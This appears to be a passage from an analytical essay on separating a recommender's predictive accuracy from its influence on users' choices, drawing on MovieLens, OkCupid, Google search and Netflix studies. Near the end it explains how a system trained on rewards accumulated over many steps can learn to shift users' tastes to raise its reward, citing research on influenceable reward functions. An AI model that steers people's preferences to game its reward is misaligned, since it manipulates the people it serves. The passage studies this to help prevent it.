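A service can also get a baseline for a particular viewer by asking what they expect before showing them the forecast. The quality of this baseline depends on how well people know their own tastes.

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) collected the guesses that Chen and colleagues later compared with the site's predictions, and they describe their method in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*. They asked each member about eight films at a time, including four from the hundred that the site ranked highest for that member, and asked how sure the member was of each guess.

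The 551 guesses that led to a rating came from 277 members. To explain what information members might have that the site lacks, Chen and colleagues divide a rating into four parts: the film's general appeal, the member's generosity with stars, how well the film suits that member, and chance factors such as mood and company. With millions of ratings, a recommender can estimate a film's appeal and a member's generosity. It can estimate the fit only from films the member has already rated, whereas the member may know that the trailer was dull or that a trusted friend loved the film.

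The researchers therefore also measured how well each forecast predicted what remained of a rating after they removed the effects of the film's and the member's averages. They tested the site's own predictions and three recommenders they had trained themselves. One predicts from the member's ratings of similar films. Another, called matrix factorisation, describes each film and each member by a list of numbers and predicts from how well the lists match. A combined model uses all the machine forecasts and facts about the film and the member.

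| Forecaster | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Correlation after removing averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The last column suggests that members knew something about how well a film would suit them, not just which films were good. When Chen and colleagues added a member's guess about a film to the combined model, the model's squared error fell by 26 per cent. Summaries of the member's earlier guesses about other films did not detectably improve the model. However, there was no statistically significant difference between the trained recommenders and members in how well they ranked one person's films.

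Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues that gave reason to expect members to do worse. People in it predicted their enjoyment of an event more accurately from a stranger's reaction than from information about the event, and a recommender also works from other people's reactions. The results may differ because MovieLens members are film enthusiasts who had heard about these films and chose which ones to answer about.

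A member's guess could also be performative, which would give it the same defect as a shown forecast. If members were repeating a number they remembered, the correlation between guesses and ratings should weaken as they forget it. The correlation was still 0.69 for ratings made at least 30 days after the guess. It fell to 0.59 after 90 days, but the recommenders' correlations, which don't depend on members' memory, fell as well. Excluding cases in which the site had asked about the film again before the rating raised the correlation to 0.75.

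A stricter check uses only the films that members had rated at least a month before saying they had not seen them, because a guess can't influence an older rating. For those films, the guesses and ratings had a correlation of 0.67, which shows that the guesses could predict ratings without influencing them. However, the recommenders did as well or better, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.73. They had plenty of data, because these were mostly older, popular films and the members had rated far more films than usual. The members had presumably watched these films and forgotten them, so a faint memory may have helped their guesses.

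Members also do not seem to have simply copied the site's predictions. Their guesses matched the site's prediction to the nearest half star 14.9 per cent of the time, compared with 13.1 per cent when the researchers paired each guess at random with a prediction for another film shown to the same member.

Selection is harder to rule out. MovieLens showed its question about three million times, and members left it unanswered 98.8 per cent of the time. They later rated 10.2 per cent of the films they had expected to give five stars, but only 0.6 per cent of those they had expected to give one. Chen and colleagues corrected for this difference by giving more weight to rated films that resembled the unrated ones. After this correction, the members' correlation for films with at least 195 earlier ratings was 0.75, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for the two standard recommenders they had trained and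 0.44 for MovieLens. The correction assumes that how much a member liked a film does not affect whether they rate it, among films alike in the recorded facts. It also does not account for the people who ignored the question, who may know their tastes less well or care less about films.

People may also choose an option other than the one they would rate highest. In another experiment that Slovic reviews, 67 per cent of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over a cheaper one that saved fewer. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the first. People who put a number on an option can evidently weigh its features differently from people who choose, so expected ratings are a fair baseline for predicting ratings but a rougher one for predicting what someone will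 watch.

### Describing a preference or demonstrating it

A service that wants to know someone's preferences without asking about every film could ask them to describe their tastes in general, or it could study their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared these two methods. Their 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs with different prizes and odds, then wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose similar lotteries for them. Later they made 13 new choices themselves. They did not know that the researchers would compare these with the AI's choices, and they saw no forecast, so none of the AI's accuracy came from its predictions influencing their choices.

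The AI, a version of Anthropic's Claude, matched 74 per cent of participants' new choices when given 13 earlier choices by the same person. It matched 71 per cent when given only the written instructions, and 65 per cent with no information about the person. Most of the score therefore required no knowledge of the individual. On easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, the AI with the earlier choices was right 99 per cent of the time, mainly reflecting people's general preference for more money over less.

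Two past choices from difficult questions were enough to do as well as the written instructions. The instructions fell short mostly because people found their preferences hard to put into words. When the AI itself wrote the description from the 13 choices, another copy of the AI using that description matched 73 per cent of the new choices.

Descriptions worked worst for people who broke a basic rule of standard decision theory, which is that dividing the chances of two prizes by the same number should not change which option a person prefers. Many people prefer a certain prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller one. For each such inconsistency in a participant's earlier choices, the match rate fell by 4.1 percentage points for the AI with the instructions and by 2.6 for the AI with the choices.

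Participants were poor judges of which source represented them better. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the more accurate version of the AI to act for them, which was not significantly better than chance. Asking people whether a service should rely on their words or their behaviour is therefore not a reliable way to find out which represents them better.

People's own statements beat machines on MovieLens but lost to past choices in the lottery study. These results are compatible because the MovieLens members made a forecast about one named film, while the lottery players had to state a general rule. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that guesses about other films could not replace the guess about the film in question. The lottery players also had no private information about a lottery, since it has no trailer or reputation.

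Past choices may not have the same advantage in a streaming service's log as they had in the lottery study. Ellis and Huang collected choices that no recommender had influenced, whereas most choices in a streaming log followed earlier recommendations.

### What a well-informed person would choose

Using the unprompted choice as the baseline seems unfair to a good recommender. If a viewer watches and enjoys a recommended film they had never heard of, this baseline counts the forecast as wrong and the service as steering, even though most people would say the service had done its job.

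Aridor and colleagues build this idea into an economic model in which people choose what they expect to value most, and recommendations change those expectations. A recommendation that doesn't change a person's choice has no value to them, however accurately it predicts what they will enjoy. An earlier field experiment on MovieLens found that recommendations do change what members expect of films. In this model, a recommender helps people only by changing what they choose, and the right baseline is what they would choose if they knew what the options were like.

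This is a good reason not to treat self-produced accuracy as a measure of harm. The unprompted choice is still needed, because someone has to find out which choices the service changed before asking whether the changes were improvements. A company that claims credit for informing its users also needs evidence about the people who switched. In the fund experiment, the researchers could calculate from the fees whether a switch was an improvement, but no such calculation exists for films.

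The well-informed choice is difficult to observe even in principle, because nobody can learn about every film in a catalogue, and no description is the same as watching one. Slovic also reports an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean that if patients who must consent to treatment form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps create those preferences as well as inform them. MacLean concluded that doctors should recognise this influence, avoid dominating patients, and spend longer talking with them.

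The same difficulty arises with a recommender, whose operator often has a commercial interest in the answer. If a service both recommends a film and supplies the description viewers judge it by, their informed choice is not independent of the service. Researchers could get closer to an independent choice by giving viewers outside reviews and trailers for a few films, withholding the service's forecasts, and recording what they choose. The result would still depend on which reviews and films the researchers picked, but they could use it to credit a recommender for telling people about a film they would like, and not for merely making a film prominent.

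### Approval afterwards

People who have watched a film know more about it than they did when they chose it, so their verdict afterwards is valuable evidence. It can also correct the other baselines, since someone may expect to enjoy a film, choose it freely and hate it. But people can come to approve of almost anything they end up with.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when people adjust what they want to what they think they can get. The fox is indifferent to the grapes only because he believes he cannot have them, so his indifference cannot justify keeping them from him. Likewise, a viewer whose service stopped offering foreign films years ago may no longer want them, and may truthfully say that the recommendations are excellent.

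Elster also argued that if preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied whatever anyone did. They would then be equally likely to approve of good and bad recommendations, so their approval would be no evidence of which kind a service had provided.

Experiments on choice blindness show that something similar can happen quickly. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

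Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, at the time. Including those they reported later, they noticed no more than 26 per cent. The similarity of the two faces did not affect how often they noticed. The reasons they gave for choices they had not made were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real ones, and some people praised features that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so the original choice still had some influence.

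Suppose everyone accepts the face they chose. Since 87 per cent also accepted the face they had rejected, acceptance is only about 1.15 times as probable when people get the face they chose as when they get the one they rejected. Acceptance alone is therefore weak evidence that the outcome matched the choice.

The effect extends beyond photographs of faces, which matter little to the person choosing. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched jams and teas after people had chosen between two, then had them sample their supposed choice again. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Wu ran a similar test with 50 people comparing AI-written answers, a kind of judgement that companies use to train language models. The participants missed 91 per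 cent of 200 swaps.

Defending a choice can also create a preference for it. Wu cites studies in which people who had accepted a swapped face tended to choose it later, and people who had defended reversed answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. A viewer who explains to a friend why they picked a film may become fonder of it, even if they picked it only because it was at the top of the screen.

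Some approval still has value. Nearly every preference has causes outside the person, so outside influence alone can't disqualify one. Elster himself contrasted the fox with people who deliberately cultivate tastes they can satisfy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, proposed that the fault lies in covert influence, where the person cannot be aware of the true explanation for their preference. Someone who asks a service to help them learn to like opera knows why their taste is changing, whereas the fox could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he understood why he thought so. The fault can't simply be that adaptation is unconscious, since most ordinary wants, such as hunger, also arise without any decision.

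Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that Colburn had not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. The test is also hard to apply. An influence can persist after it is disclosed, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues found with biased writing assistants. The philosopher David Enoch argues more narrowly that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice has shaped them, a claim that would not apply to most film recommendations.

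In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), Richard Pettigrew looks instead at how an influence changes what a person wants. In one example, Holt does not want children but has one under heavy pressure from a partner and society. While raising the child, Holt comes to see the work differently and to value it. Pettigrew thinks that Holt can fully consent to a second child, despite the unjust pressure, because the new preference came from close attention to parenthood itself. He contrasts Holt with people who learn to want what others will not punish them for wanting, or who have never come across another way of thinking.

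His cases involve much greater pressure than a recommendation does, but the distinction still applies. Suppose a viewer tries a documentary because a service put it first, watches closely and comes to love documentaries. Their reason for the new preference comes from the documentaries themselves. Their approval counts for a good deal, and a rule that penalised every change in preference would wrongly treat this one as damage. Approval counts for less from a viewer who has seen nothing but documentaries for years, because they have little to compare them with.

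Approval is also more informative when people could easily have said no. A rating given some weeks later, by someone who knows how the service selected the film and has recently watched others it did not select, is better evidence than a thumbs-up as the credits roll. Even then, the approval rate needs its own baseline. If 54 of the 60 people who watched the recommended film (90 per cent) were glad they did, but 90 per cent of viewers are glad about whatever they watch, the approval rate does not show that the recommendation helped.

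## Measuring how much of the accuracy the system produced itself

A hit rate, like an approval rate, needs a comparison group. A service can create one with a holdout, a randomly chosen set of people or items whose forecasts it records but doesn't show. The hit rate in the holdout estimates how well the service predicts unprompted choices. Subtracting it from the hit rate for shown forecasts estimates how much accuracy the service produced by showing them.

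### Running a holdout

The service has to record every forecast before the forecast can affect anyone. On a streaming service, the model picks a film for each viewer, and the service stores the film's title, the time and the rule for deciding later whether the forecast was right. A random draw then decides who sees the recommendation. If the draw came first, the two groups could end up with forecasts of different quality, for example because the system skips its slowest calculations for people who won't see the result.

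The scoring rule has to work for both groups. Many services count a click on a recommendation as a success, but people in the holdout have no recommendation to click on. A service can instead count a success if the viewer watches the film within seven days, however they found it.

The service then withholds some forecasts at random. It can randomise by person, so that some viewers see no recommendations, or by film, so that each viewer sees recommendations for only some of the forecast films. Randomising by film lets the service compare each viewer with themselves, so differences between people don't affect the comparison.

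A further group sees the film without the recommendation, for example in a plain list with no match score or "top pick" label. Comparing its hit rate with those of the other groups separates the effect of learning that a film exists from the effect of being told you will like it.

Suppose forecasts are correct 70 per cent of the time when withheld, 73 per cent when the film appears in a plain list and 80 per cent when it is recommended. The service then produced ten of the 80 percentage points itself, three by making people aware of the film and seven by recommending it. The ten points are a net figure, because listing or recommending the film may also have put off some people who would otherwise have chosen it. If nobody was put off, a third of the 30 per cent who would otherwise have chosen something else must have switched to the forecast film. If some people were, more than a third must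 have switched, but we can't tell from the holdout how many more.

The last step is to check for spillover, where showing a forecast to one person affects someone in the holdout. If viewers tell friends in the holdout about a recommended film, the holdout's hit rate rises and the service's contribution looks smaller than it is. Randomising whole households or towns reduces the problem. The service can also test for spillover by withholding forecasts from 10 per cent of viewers in some towns and 50 per cent in others. Spillover is occurring if people in the holdout choose the forecast film more often in the 10 per cent towns.

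Recommending one film can also make a viewer less likely to pick another. Suppose a viewer will watch one film tonight and is equally likely to pick A or B. The service recommends A and puts B in the holdout, and the chances become 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. Comparing the two films suggests that the recommendation raised A's chances by 20 percentage points, but it raised A's by only 10 and lowered B's by 10. Leaving a few viewers without any recommendations would reveal the error, because they would still pick each film half the time.

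### How many people a test needs

Suppose a company's shown forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time, and a sceptic suspects that the figure would be 70 per cent if it withheld them. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.8416√(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*p* − *q*)²,

where *p* and *q* are the two hit rates and *m* is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided threshold of 5 per cent, which means that if forecasts had no effect, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.8416 corresponds to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.7, the formula gives 293.2, so each group needs 294 people.

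Smaller differences need much larger groups, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

| Hit rate if shown | Hit rate if withheld | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 294 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,094 |
| 80% | 79% | about 25,600 |

A company that tested 294 people per group and found no significant difference could not conclude that its forecasts had no influence. A test of that size would miss a real difference of five points about 70 per cent of the time. Even if the two groups scored 80 and 70 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 17 points. Narrowing the interval to two points either side of the estimate would take about 3,600 people per group.

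The formula assumes that each person contributes one forecast. If each contributes ten, and the results for one person have a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many forecasts, or about 820 forecasts from 82 people. Treating 294 forecasts from 30 people as independent would overstate the evidence.

### Earlier recommendations affect today's holdout

People in a holdout still have the tastes they formed under last year's recommendations. In the documentary example with memory, the service had raised the share of viewers who chose the film by 45 points, but that share fell by only about 11 points in the first round after the service withdrew the forecast. A one-round holdout would therefore miss most of the effect.

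A longer holdout would capture more of the system's effect, since the share kept falling. But some people may cancel their subscriptions because they miss the recommendations, and those who stay are probably the ones who needed them least. The analyst should therefore count everyone originally selected for the holdout, including those who left.

Another option is to withhold forecasts from some new members, starting on their first day, and compare those members with other new members. The service has not influenced the first group's tastes, though other services have. The result may not apply to long-standing members, because the service has more data on them and they may trust it more.

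### False match scores at OkCupid

An experimenter can also show people a forecast that the model did not make. The dating site OkCupid showed each pair of members a match percentage calculated from their answers to questions, and this percentage predicted well which pairs would have long conversations. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, Rudder (2014), a co-founder of the site, described how OkCupid tested whether the percentage worked only because members believed it. The site told some pairs with a calculated match of 30 per cent that their match was 90 per cent, and told some pairs with a calculated match of 90 per cent that theirs was 30 per cent.

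OkCupid counted an exchange of four messages as a real conversation. MediaPost reported the results for all four combinations. Malysz (2016) explains in *OKCupid* that each result is the chance that a first message led to a conversation.

| True match | Site displayed 30% | Site displayed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

In the site's ordinary log, pairs saw only their true scores, and good matches talked twice as often as bad ones, a difference of ten percentage points. Showing some pairs false scores made it possible to separate the effect of the display from that of compatibility. Displaying 90 instead of 30 added seven points for bad matches and four for good ones. Being a good match added six points when the site displayed 30 and three when it displayed 90. The display therefore accounts for between four and seven of the ten points, and true compatibility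 for the rest. Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth".

The false score also made members more likely to write. Malysz reports that members sent a first message to a 30 per cent match 14.2 per cent of the time when shown the true score and 16.9 per cent of the time when shown the false one. For every 1,000 chances to write, that makes about 14 conversations with the true score and 29 with the false one. This comparison is also fairer than the one between the 10 and 17 per cent figures, which may describe different kinds of sender because the false score may have changed which members wrote.

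Wade (2014), in *does homogamy matter*, points out that members could also see each other's profiles, pictures and answers, so they had plenty of evidence against a false score. One reader replied that many people probably don't read profiles closely, and another that OkCupid had published too little data to judge whether the differences were significant. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 10 to 17 per cent takes about 370 first messages per group, while detecting a rise from 17 to 20 per cent takes about 2,600. The evidence that the displayed score matters is therefore likely to be stronger than the evidence that compatibility still matters once people see a score of 90.

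Exchanging four messages is also a weak test of compatibility, because two people who disagree about religion or children may not find out until later. The true match could therefore matter more for relationships than for opening conversations. OkCupid also reported no group that saw no score, so it is impossible to tell how much a displayed 90 attracted people and how much a displayed 30 put them off.

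### Consent to false and withheld forecasts

OkCupid's members did not know about the experiment while it ran. Rudder wrote that the site told them the correct percentages afterwards, and argued that anyone who uses the internet is in hundreds of experiments at any time. According to the Prindle Institute's *Social Media Experiments*, his defence was that the site needed experiments to improve.

MediaPost thought OkCupid's experiment was worse than Facebook's, which filtered the news feeds of about 700,000 users, because Facebook had not actively lied to anyone. After the Facebook experiment, law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry had urged the US Federal Trade Commission to examine online research. They argued that secret experiments can be a deceptive trade practice because a reasonable consumer would want to know about them before deciding whether to use a service.

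A holdout can do less damage than false scores, because a service can withhold a recommendation without deceiving anyone. People in the holdout may miss a good suggestion, but nobody knows how much the suggestions help until someone runs the test. OkCupid could correct a false score later, but the correction came too late for any two people who would have got on well and never wrote to each other because the site displayed 30 per cent.

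A service that needs to show false forecasts could ask people beforehand to agree that some scores in a given month will be wrong. But people who know that some scores are false will probably trust all of them less, so the experiment will underestimate how much forecasts usually influence choices. The volunteers may also differ from other users.

### Films held back at MovieLens

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues ran a holdout with volunteers on MovieLens, which they report in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022). In spring 2021 they invited 4,572 active members, and 1,452 enrolled. Their main analysis covers 1,006.

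For each member, the researchers ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They went down the list three films at a time, randomly assigning one to be withheld, one to be exposed and one to be available for recommendation, so that the three sets had similar predicted ratings. For about six months, the eight "top picks" on the member's homepage came only from the recommendation set. When members visited, they filled in a survey that showed the titles and posters of ten films, without predicted ratings, and asked whether they had watched each film and how much they expected to like it. Exposed films appeared only in the survey, films in the recommendation set could appear in both the survey and the top picks, and withheld films appeared in neither.

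MovieLens does not stream films, so the researchers relied on what members reported. Under their stricter measure, a film counted as watched if the member rated it after marking it as unseen, or gave a viewing date during the experiment.

| Films compared | Withheld films watched | Added by exposure | Added by recommendation | Recommended films watched | Share of those viewings due to the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
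| All 750 for each member | 0.7% | 0.1 points | 0.8 points | 1.6% | about 56% |
| Only threes from which the site showed at least one film | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 1.8 points | 3.2% | about 62% |

The first row includes many films that the site never showed. The second is closer to the effect of a recommendation that a member saw, though it still includes some films that stayed off the homepage. The paper's introduction describes the 1.8 points as the total increase over withheld films, which would lower the share to 60 per cent, but in the regression results they are additional to the effect of exposure. By either count, most viewings of recommended films would not have happened without the site.

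Of every 1,000 recommended films, members would have watched 12 anyway and watched another 20 because of the site. The site's influence can seem strong, because it produced 20 of the 32 successes, or weak, because members ignored 968 recommendations and the site led them to watch only about 2 per cent of the films they would otherwise have skipped. In the accuracy formula, *s* is about 0.02, but *a* is only 0.012, so even a weak influence can produce most of the hits. This is likely whenever a service forecasts something that people rarely do.

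The experiment also gives the best field evidence that recommendations work partly by informing people. In one comparison, recommending a film raised the chance that a member would open its details page from 1.2 per cent by 4.5 percentage points, while exposure made no detectable difference. On average, recommendations did not change members' expectations of films. But when members had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, also concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced members.

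But information helps people only if it is accurate. Chen and colleagues found that members' own guesses predicted their later ratings much better than the site's predictions did, so moving towards the site's number may sometimes have made members' expectations less accurate. MovieLens has no commercial reason to favour any film, but Aridor and colleagues note that a platform could use the same influence to steer people towards products that earn it more.

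About two thirds of the invited members did not enrol, and those who did had each rated more than 100 films, so they may respond to recommendations differently from casual viewers. Competition between films could also have inflated the result, since members who watched a recommended film had less time to watch a withheld one.

### Changing the order of search results

A search engine cannot easily withhold its forecast, because it has to list the results in some order. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, in *An engine not a camera*, therefore measured what happens when the order changes. They used a quantity called performative power, which is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by choosing a different action from a given set:

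performative power = max over *a* in *A* of the average over *u* in *U* of E|*z*(*u*, current action) − *z*(*u*, *a*)|.

Here *U* is a population of people or searches, *A* is the set of alternatives the platform could adopt, and *z* is the outcome of interest, such as whether someone clicks a particular link. E is the expected value, which averages over chance. The result depends on *A*, so a platform has more performative power if *A* includes removing a link altogether than if it includes only moving the link down one place.

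The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged the results pages of Google and Bing before the user saw them. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or combined these changes. It did not add or rewrite anything. The rearrangement took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice, and if someone repeated a search, they got the same arrangement. More than 80 participants made about 57,000 searches over five months.

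On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 per cent on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the page also had advertisements or shopping boxes, the combined effect was a 66 per cent drop in clicks. The effects appeared larger on Bing, but participants used it too rarely for a precise estimate.

If people based their clicks only on fixed preferences among the links, the order would make no difference. Suppose 40 of 100 people click the top Google result, but only about 23 of them would still click the same link in second place. The other 17 clicks depended on the position, so a company that presented all 40 as correct predictions of what people wanted would overstate its engine's accuracy. The 17-click difference is a lower bound on Google's performative power over clicks, because Google could do far more to a link than move it down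 one place.

Part of the effect may reflect sensible behaviour, since checking every link takes time and people have good reason to expect the first result to be useful if it usually has been. The experiment cannot show how long that trust would last if the order became worse, because it assumes that altering one search does not affect how the same person behaves in the next. That assumption is reasonable for small, unnoticed changes, but if a search engine demoted good results for a year, people might learn to scroll further.

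The browser extension shows that outsiders can measure a platform's influence without its cooperation, which is useful when regulators and companies disagree. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for demoting rival shopping-comparison services in its search results while displaying its own prominently. Google contested the Commission's analysis of how position affects clicks, but the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

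### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Companies often report how much activity passes through their recommendations, which readers can easily mistake for how much the recommendations caused. A University of Florida article (2018) cites a report by the consultancy McKinsey that attributed 35 per cent of Amazon's sales to recommendations. "These estimates are hard to believe," said Anuj Kumar, a business professor at the university. Recommendations make some products more visible but also draw shoppers away from the product they came for, so a sale through a recommendation may replace another sale.

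Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, tried to separate the clicks that Amazon's recommendations caused from those that would have happened without them. Someone who looks at a tent and clicks on a recommended sleeping bag may have been planning to search for sleeping bags anyway. Instead of running an experiment, the researchers looked for products whose visitors suddenly increased, as might happen after a mention on television, while the number of people going directly to the recommended product stayed flat. This suggests that interest in the recommended product had not risen for some other reason, so they could credit the extra clicks on it to the recommendation.

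They applied this method to browsing records from 2.1 million people and more than 4,000 products, and estimated that at least 75 per cent of clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without the recommendations. This is strong evidence that a raw count of clicks can exaggerate a recommender's influence. The estimate covers clicks, not purchases, and applies most directly to products with sudden jumps in traffic, whose new visitors may behave differently from Amazon's usual customers.

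By the Amazon estimate, the recommender caused at most a quarter of clicks, compared with about 60 per cent of viewings at MovieLens. Shoppers who have found a tent often know what else they need, whereas people go to MovieLens to find films they haven't thought of. The share that a system produces therefore depends on what people use it for as well as on the system, so a figure from one service is a poor guide to another.

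### Selection, exposure and targeting at Netflix

The most detailed evidence that much of a recommender's success comes from learning is from Netflix. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of viewers' choices to 35 days of records from about two million US subscribers, who could choose among some 7,000 titles. In the model, a viewer's chance of watching a title depends on how well it suits the tastes implied by their viewing history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The researchers estimated this bonus from the small random variations that Netflix adds to its recommendations.

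They then compared two probabilities. One is the chance that a viewer whom Netflix targets with a title watches it after seeing the recommendation. The other is the chance that an average viewer watches it without a recommendation. The model divides the gap between them into three parts:

- Selection, 51.3 per cent of the gap, is how much likelier targeted viewers are to watch even without the recommendation.
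- Exposure, 6.8 per cent, is how much a recommendation raises an average viewer's chance of watching. At MovieLens, the same word meant seeing a film without a recommendation.
- Targeting, 41.9 per cent, is how much more a recommendation raises the chance for targeted viewers than for average ones.

Zielnicki and colleagues also report that recommending a title to an average viewer roughly triples the chance that they watch it, which is enough to reconstruct the proportions. If one average viewer in 1,000 would watch a title without a recommendation, the other figures are approximately as follows.

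| Per 1,000 viewers | Watch without a recommendation | Watch with a recommendation | Added by recommending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average viewers | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Targeted viewers | 16 | 30 | 14 |

The gap is 30 − 1 = 29 viewers: 15 from selection, 2 from exposure and 12 from targeting. The 15 from selection are good evidence of learning, because Netflix had found people who were 16 times as likely as average to watch the title unprompted. A recommender that worked only by putting titles in front of people would have little or no gap from selection.

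The 6.8 per cent is only part of the influence. Targeting is also an effect of recommending, because those 12 viewers would not have watched if Netflix had left the title off their homepage. On this reconstruction, exposure and targeting together account for 14 of the 30 targeted viewers who watched, or about 47 per cent, which is closer to the MovieLens result than 6.8 per cent is.

Targeting could work by giving viewers useful information, since someone who loves Danish crime dramas gains more than most people from hearing that a new one has arrived. It could also work by finding people who will watch whatever Netflix shows them. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, because its model gives every viewer the same bonus for a title in a given part of the page. If the bonus triples the odds of watching, it raises a 1 per cent chance to about 3 per cent and a 20 per cent chance to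 about 43 per cent, so it adds many more percentage points for people who were already interested. The model therefore attributes differences in response to people's tastes and the other titles available to them, with no separate term for how easily each viewer is persuaded.

A holdout with ratings could help separate the two explanations. Suppose the 16 targeted viewers who watch without a recommendation give the title an average of four stars, while the 30 who watch with one give it 3.5. If the recommendation doesn't change the ratings of the 16 who would have watched anyway, the other 14 must have given it about 2.9 stars on average, which would suggest that many of them enjoyed it less than they expected. If all 30 averaged four stars, the recommendation probably introduced people to something they liked.

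Another result from the study supports the view that steering is limited. If Netflix recommended titles at random, the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day would fall by only an estimated 16 per cent. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce it by 12 per cent, and an older personalised method by 4 per cent. Without the recommendations, then, subscribers would mostly find something else to watch, even though recommendations are widely said to influence about 80 per cent of viewing. But a recommender that has little effect on whether people watch can still greatly change what they watch. Zielnicki and colleagues also think the drop in viewing could be larger in reality, because subscribers who saw poor recommendations would stop trusting them.

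The researchers tested the model in an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix made some categories of title more prominent and others less so. The correlation between the predicted and actual shifts in viewing was 0.86. This is good evidence that the model captures how viewers substitute one title for another, but less direct evidence for the division into selection, exposure and targeting, because the experiment did not measure those separately.

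Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth, Guy Aridor, had been a paid contractor. Netflix could benefit whether the study found that its recommender adds a lot of viewing or that it mostly serves existing tastes. Only Netflix has the data, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis.

### Frozen recommendations at Netflix

A second Netflix study, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), used an experiment that did not withhold recommendations. It analysed 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the period. All the researchers worked at Netflix at the time.

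Subscribers with the updated recommender watched more in total, and a larger share of what they watched came from recommendations. Their viewing also shifted from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, with little change for the most obscure. Aridor and colleagues attribute this to better learning. When a recommender has little information about who would like a less popular title, it recommends a hit instead. As it improves, it can recommend the less popular title to people who would prefer it, some of whom would otherwise have watched nothing.

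Both groups received recommendations, so the experiment measures the effect of two months of improvements, not the effect of recommending. It therefore cannot show how much of Netflix's accuracy the system produced itself. The larger share of viewing from recommendations would raise a hit rate based on accepted suggestions, but that increase could come from predicting people's tastes better or from influencing their choices more.

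The rise in total viewing does not show that titles suited their viewers better on average, either. In the researchers' own model, an improved recommender can lead some viewers to switch from a hit to something they like more, which raises the average. It can also lead others, who would have done something else that evening, to watch a title they only mildly enjoy, which lowers it. Total viewing goes up even if the second effect is larger.

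## Keeping training from rewarding influence over users

As the documentary example showed, a company that tests versions of a recommender and keeps whichever scores better can end up rewarding influence. A recommender can also influence people by accident, when nothing in its training favours doing so. Engineers can correct accidental influence once they have measured it, but training that rewards influence will keep recreating it.

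### Accidental and rewarded steering

Refitting a model to past data can steer people by accident. The forecasts may drift far, as they did for the documentary, but the procedure doesn't account for their effect on people, so it never selects a forecast for that effect.

A system rewarded for results over many steps can get more reward by changing people. Suppose a viewer watches half of the comedies a service recommends but only 30 per cent of the true-crime series. After ten evenings of true-crime recommendations, the viewer comes to like them and watches 80 per cent. A system rewarded only for tonight's viewing will recommend comedies. Over 30 evenings, however, comedies produce 15 viewings on average, while true crime produces 19, with 3 in the first ten evenings and 16 in the next twenty. True crime has the higher average total from the seventeenth evening on.

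A system can arrive at this plan through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on rewards added up over a sequence of actions. It needs only data in which more viewing follows early true-crime recommendations, and it doesn't need a concept of taste. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proved a general version of this for a simplified world where a person's preferences can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, then over a long enough period the highest-scoring behaviour always causes the change.

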